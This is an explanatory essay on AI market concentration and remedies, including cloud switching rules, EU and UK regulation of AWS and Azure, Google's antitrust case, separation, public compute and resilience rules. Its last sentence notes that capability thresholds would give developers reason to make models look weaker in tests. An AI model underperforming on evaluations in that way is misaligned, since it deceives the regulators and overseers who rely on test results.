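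This objection gained some support in 2026, when politicians campaigned to restrict AI and AI tycoons worried about hurting the candidates they backed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not notice the change in time, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion. If Hadshar is right about an early point of no return, resistance has the best chance while people can still learn about AI without relying on it. Resistance also wouldn't guarantee a good result. Jedlička expects it to make the future less predictable, with sudden breaks and reversals.

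### The railway barons and their limits

In *AI's railroad to corruption*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman looks for a precedent in America's Gilded Age, the decades of rapid growth and corruption in the late 19th century. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of its economic output each year. Railway building took 2.24% of output a year between 1870 and 1890.

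The railways helped a few industrialists become extremely rich. These industrialists formed trusts that could charge monopoly prices, and often bribed politicians to ignore this. The historian Richard White, whom the journalist Derek Thompson interviewed, argues that the railways also created the modern lobbying industry. Railway owners could decide which land became valuable by choosing where to put stations. Zuckerman thinks AI companies will have a similar but hidden influence over people's choices as AI becomes the main way to find information.

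Spending alone doesn't establish the comparison with railways, since part of the AI figure is a forecast and a costly boom can ruin company owners. AI companies could also become more powerful than the railways did in some ways. Princeton CITP notes that railways came to charge by weight and distance, and could not take a share of what a farmer earned from the crop. They also couldn't easily see which farms were most profitable, and had little ability to run farms themselves. A cloud company can see which of its customers' AI products are popular and launch a competing one.

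Railway track stayed useful for decades, which gave its owners an advantage that AI companies lack. Princeton CITP puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, so an AI company that stopped investing would soon fall behind. The need to keep buying chips makes an AI company's position less secure, but it also favours the few companies that can afford to do so.

The Gilded Age eventually ended, as reformers introduced the secret ballot and let citizens propose laws directly, and journalists exposed corruption. But the law Congress passed in 1887 to regulate the railways took nearly two decades to become effective, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. Throughout that time the railways needed workers, who could strike, and farmers, who could vote for politicians who promised to regulate freight rates. If AI leaves people with that kind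 of bargaining power, then judging by the railways, the damage could last for decades but voters could still repair it. The argument that AI could concentrate power permanently depends on AI taking that bargaining power away, which no earlier technology has done.

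## What competition law and other rules could change

The best remedy depends on why customers become dependent. If firms deliberately make leaving hard, a regulator can ban the practices and fine firms that continue. If each firm hurries because its rivals do, only a binding limit on all of them will slow them down. If customers build their work around a product because it is useful, there is nobody to punish, so it makes more sense to make switching easier and keep a backup, such as a second supplier or staff who can still do the job.

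| Remedy | If lock-in is deliberate | If firms are racing | If dependence is unplanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules and fines | Remove the barriers, if they come in time | Do little to slow anyone | Find little to ban |
| Binding limits on pace | Leave the barriers in place | Slow every firm they cover | Give customers time to prepare |
| Easier switching | Lowers the price firms can charge later | May make the race harder to slow | Removes much of the problem |
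| Spare capacity | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Spare capacity helps whatever the cause, but somebody has to pay for it every year. Easier switching helps in two of the three cases. If a rule cut the switching cost in the two-period example from 8 to 2, customers who had already signed up would pay 12 instead of 18. This holds whoever created the barrier, so the regulator would not have to prove a motive.

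New customers gain less, because firms offer smaller discounts to win someone who can easily leave. With full competition for new customers, the first price rises from 2 to 8, the later price falls from 18 to 12, and the total stays at 20. Where only a few firms could afford early losses, the customer used to pay 6 and then 18, a total of 24. It now pays at most 10 and then 12, a total of at most 22.

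Easier switching can also make a race harder to stop. In the two-firm race, a firm that went fast alone earned 8 and its slow rival earned 1. If customers could switch instantly, the fast firm might earn 10 and the slow one nothing. A fine of 4 was enough to keep both firms slow when switching was harder. With easier switching, a firm that breaks the limit and pays the fine keeps 6, the same as it earns by obeying. A government that wants easier switching and a slower race therefore needs a larger fine.

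### Rules on leaving a cloud provider

The European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since September 12, 2025. A customer must give at most two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if that is technically impossible. Companies that rent out raw computing power must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from its new provider. Sellers of more finished software only have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format.

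Until January 12, 2027, cloud providers may charge customers for switching, but no more than the switch costs the provider. After that date, switching must be free. Providers may still charge, at cost, for moving data between two clouds that a customer uses side by side.

Exit fees are seldom the largest expense of switching clouds. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a company would pay $50,000 to move a million gigabytes of data. If ten engineers then needed a year to rebuild its programs for the new cloud, they might cost $2 million. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) calls moving an application "still the hard part". The Data Act also doesn't ban penalties for ending a contract early. An AI developer that still owed $2.4 billion under a spending commitment would gain little from moving its data for free.

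A second EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), reaches further. It sets special rules for "gatekeepers", the companies that control important digital services. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission applied it to cloud computing for the first time, naming Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. Companies usually become gatekeepers by passing thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that cloud providers had stayed outside the law because they mostly sell to businesses under contract, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission instead used its power to investigate companies below the thresholds.

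The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the reasons for the designation. The two services are the largest in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Their technical features make it difficult for businesses to leave, and heavy investment in AI reinforces their position. The Commission did not have to decide whether either company had planned this, so the finding supports the claim that customers are dependent but provides little evidence that the companies intended it.

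Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Kirkwood explains that one article of the law stops a gatekeeper from restricting users who want to switch between the software offered through its service. The Commission could use it to separate a cloud provider's own software from its computing power. Another article requires continuous, real-time access to data, which would help customers switch providers. But few of the other articles suit cloud computing, and a third investigation is still open into whether the law can deal with cloud providers' practices. The decision does not cover Google, which has about 14% of the world cloud market.

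In Britain, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider giving the same two companies strategic market status in cloud services. On March 31, 2026, the CMA's board decided to accept voluntary commitments from them, which Tech Policy Press describes as non-binding. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the companies agreed to reduce or remove exit fees, charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's. They also extended to Britain the technical standards they had adopted to comply with the Data Act.

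The Stack reports that British customers can now also move data out for free when they leave a single Azure or AWS service but keep the others. A company can therefore move one program at a time, which is less risky than moving everything at once. Both providers made such changes within months, which suggests that the old charges were a choice. But Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) limits the company's changes to British customers, so Microsoft has made leaving easier mainly where a regulator was pressing it.

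Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* argues that only enforceable commitments will work, because large technology firms often find ways around what regulators ask of them. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* promised to review progress after six months. According to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026), the regulator found that AWS and Microsoft could do more and kept open the possibility of a full investigation. The threat of that investigation is the main thing holding the companies to their promises.

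The British case about Microsoft's business software matters more to many offices because it could determine whether a rival assistant can read a company's own emails and documents. *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (CMA, 2026) includes a roadmap of possible measures, but the CMA can impose them only if it confirms Microsoft's special status in February 2027.

### Google and the next default

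American competition law has dealt with AI products mainly as a side effect of the government's case about web search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, by paying phone and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The remedies he ordered in September 2025 also cover Google's chatbot, Gemini, because Google could have used similar payments to win the chatbot market.

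The ruling bans exclusive deals and stops Google from requiring phone companies to install Gemini in order to get Google's app store. Default deals can last only a year, so rivals can bid for them annually. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI developers. The rules last six years if they survive the appeals.

The ruling came before Gemini dominated any market, which is unusual for a competition case. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, think courts and regulators must act early because fines and lengthy cases rarely restore lost competition. But Google is still allowed to pay for placement, so a start-up with a better assistant has to match those payments each year or hope that people change the setting themselves.

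Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors in search. On the design reading, his refusal was a missed opportunity, because Google kept a product it can use to promote Gemini. On the other two readings, it was sensible to wait to see whether the new competition was enough.

### Changing who owns what

Some critics want to change the structure of the industry. Stucke and Ezrachi describe a competitive AI industry as one where each layer has several rivals and no company works in more than one. A law separating cloud computing from model development would move the industry in that direction. If Amazon could not build models or own a stake in a model developer, it would have no model to favour over its customers' products, and less use for what it learns about their sales.

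Separation would cause developers to lose some of their richest investors, and customers would still depend on Amazon's cloud as much as before.

In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal over other producers'. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it merely owned shares. If a similar rule for technology firms had the same gap, it would not cover Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

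The 1956 settlement with AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, is a more encouraging example. AT&T agreed to license more than 7,800 patents for free and to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) cites research that found a 15% increase in later inventions building on those patents in other fields. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had held back inventions such as the answering machine because they threatened its business.

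But AT&T's monopoly profits paid for the laboratory behind these inventions, and Corrigan accepts that too much competition can reduce research. Forced licensing would also be riskier for AI models than for telephone patents, because a licensed copy of a dangerous model is as dangerous as the original.

### Taking your agent's memory with you

A narrower measure would give people the right to transfer what a personal AI agent has learned about them to a rival agent. The old supplier would have to export a user's preferences, instructions and permissions in a standard format, and platforms would have to give rival agents the same access to email and calendars as their own. Colville thinks the dangers of powerful agents are much smaller when people can easily switch to another. The traveller whose agent overcharged her by $200 a year would switch if the transfer took only $10 worth of her time.

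Britain has tested mandatory data sharing in banking. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to share account data with other companies when customers asked. By mid-2025 about 15 million people and businesses were using the system, known as Open Banking, mostly to make payments and manage their money. The order led to many new services but not to mass switching between banks.

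Agents would be harder to regulate this way. A payment of £40 means the same thing at every bank, but one agent's notes about a user may be of little use to another agent. A file recording years of someone's habits and permissions would also be very attractive to thieves.

### Public computing and open-weight models

Governments could also build their own data centres, so that researchers and small companies could train models without signing a long contract with Amazon or Microsoft. But governments would struggle to match the scale of private investment. In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres, to be spent over several years, while the five largest US technology firms were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026 alone. Public centres would also not reduce the dependence on Nvidia's chips.

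Europe's earlier attempts to build an alternative cloud suggest that new ones could also fail. Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2020 to connect European providers under common standards, but it never became a serious rival to the American companies. The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) includes an interview with Francesco Bonfiglio, who used to run Gaia-X, titled "Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed".

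The same collection treats public purchasing as a way to change the market. Governments already buy a lot of software and could require easy data export and a second supplier in every contract. At present, their purchases may instead reinforce the existing market. Tech Policy Press reports that smaller British cloud providers consistently saw public contracts as a barrier, and that some complained that agencies had not opened them to fair competition.

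The European Commission has since proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four tiers by how well they protect European control. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the Commission warns in its proposal that special European versions of American clouds "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign laws may still reach the data or disrupt the service. The proposal would still allow American providers to keep expanding in Europe.

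Supporting open-weight models costs less than building a rival cloud. A government could pay universities to train and publish a model, or use such models in its own offices. Closed suppliers could then charge extra only for what their models did better, because customers could always switch to an open one. Public bodies are able to train such models. Swiss public universities published one called Apertus in September 2025, trained on a public supercomputer, though the leading commercial models were already well ahead. The main objection is safety, because nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

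### Setting prices as for water or electricity

If one supplier took over the market, a regulator could set its prices at a level that covers its costs and a modest profit. In 1984 Britain limited the average increase in British Telecom's main charges to three percentage points below inflation. Such a cap works when costs change slowly.

AI prices change too fast for price regulation. If a regulator capped a price at $10 and required it to fall by 3% a year, the cap would still be about $9.60 after 16 months. At the rate of decline recorded for models as good as GPT-4, competition would have brought the price down to $1 by then. A regulator would also have to control both access and usage fees, as Athey and Scott Morton showed, and watch for suppliers that kept the price but made the service worse. Price rules suit charges that barely change, such as cloud exit fees, which the Data Act will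 in effect cap at zero.

### Four markets that AI could become

Whether the benefits of each remedy outweigh its drawbacks depends partly on how the industry develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios, based on how interchangeable models will be and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Gahntz works with Mozilla and the Economic Democracy Fund, and wants markets where power isn't concentrated in a few companies. The remedies in the last column are based on where power would lie in each scenario.

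| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Who gains | Most useful remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application makers, owners of distribution, cloud and chip firms | Cloud switching, limits on bundling and defaults |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of computing power, with an opening for application makers | Cloud switching, public computing, separation of cloud and models |
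| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Low | Firms with their own industry data, cloud and chip firms | Data portability, control of mergers |
| Big AI | No | High | A few developers and the largest technology firms | Separation, price rules, fallbacks that work without AI |

Gahntz thinks that, of the four scenarios, only Big AI would justify what investors now pay for the leading developers. Investors are therefore betting on the scenario that customers have most reason to fear. The developers will disappoint their shareholders if models stay cheap and easy to replace, though the investors' bet is not evidence that the developers plan to trap anyone.

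The evidence from 2026 looks more like one of the two scenarios with interchangeable models. Businesses that pay by use can usually change models within weeks, and open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the leaders. A price regulator for models set up in 2025 would have had little to do. But Gahntz considers the question unsettled, and a developer that used its best model to pull further ahead could still bring about Big AI.

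Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would help in most of the scenarios, including making services work together, cutting the cost of changing cloud provider, buying from alternative suppliers, and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. CFG's *AI Preparedness* takes a similar approach with five other futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems improve themselves, and identifies twenty policies for Europe.

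Chip and computing companies gain in all four of Gahntz's scenarios, yet few of the remedies would affect the firms furthest upstream in the supply chain. A right to switch suppliers doesn't help a chipmaker that needs ASML's machines, because no second supplier exists. Competition law can stop a sole supplier from abusing its position, but a competitor would take many years to build.

### Making critical suppliers survivable

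Competition rules make it easier to leave a supplier, but they don't keep a hospital running when that supplier fails. Kirkwood mentions a worldwide Microsoft outage from November 12 to 14, 2026, which disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing.

Companies tend to prepare too little for such failures, because other people bear much of the damage. Suppose a payments company could keep a second supplier on standby for $2 million a year. Without it, the company faces a 10% chance each year of an outage that would cost it $10 million and its customers $40 million. The standby would save the company an average of only $1 million a year, so the company doesn't pay for it. But it would save the company and its customers an average of $5 million a year between them, which is more than it costs.

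Financial regulators already address dependence on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, makes banks and insurers list their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and have tested plans for leaving suppliers that support critical work. It also lets European authorities inspect the most important suppliers directly. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

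A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore has a supervised cloud provider and an unsupervised model developer. Regulators could add the largest developers to the list of supervised providers, and could apply similar rules to hospitals and tax offices. They would also need to make organisations practise their backup plans, for example by switching to the backup for a day each year. When the AI failed at the customer service desk, a written plan alone would not have helped staff answer more queries.

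Such rules have drawbacks. A second contract costs money, and official supervision may make the largest suppliers look safer than small ones, so cautious banks may choose them more often.

### When safety rules protect the leaders

Safety rules could make the industry more concentrated, as David Sacks warned about the November proposals for a slowdown. CERRE (2026), from a Brussels research centre, distinguishes two ways for a state to govern AI. The state can control the technology directly, or it can influence how much power private companies have and how widely that power is spread. A rule meant to control the technology can unintentionally change the amount or spread of that power.

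The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites when enforcement of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, began in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of these changes had faded by the end of the year, but they lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying the most attention.

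For AI developers, a delay can matter as much as the cost of paperwork. If outside tests delay a release by 60 days, a leading developer can keep selling its older models. A newcomer that has no product yet and spends $50 million a month has to find another $100 million before its first sale.

A government can reduce the cost to newcomers by doing the testing itself and charging in proportion to revenue. At 0.2% of revenue, the start-up that faced a $20 million compliance bill would pay $40,000. Hiring enough public testers to keep the queue short would also help, though the agency would have to recruit them from an industry that pays far more.

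Exempting small developers altogether is simpler, but a threshold based on what a model can do would cover dangerous models from small companies and exempt harmless models from companies of any size. The regulator would need a reliable way to measure capability, and developers would have a reason to make their models look weaker in tests than they are.
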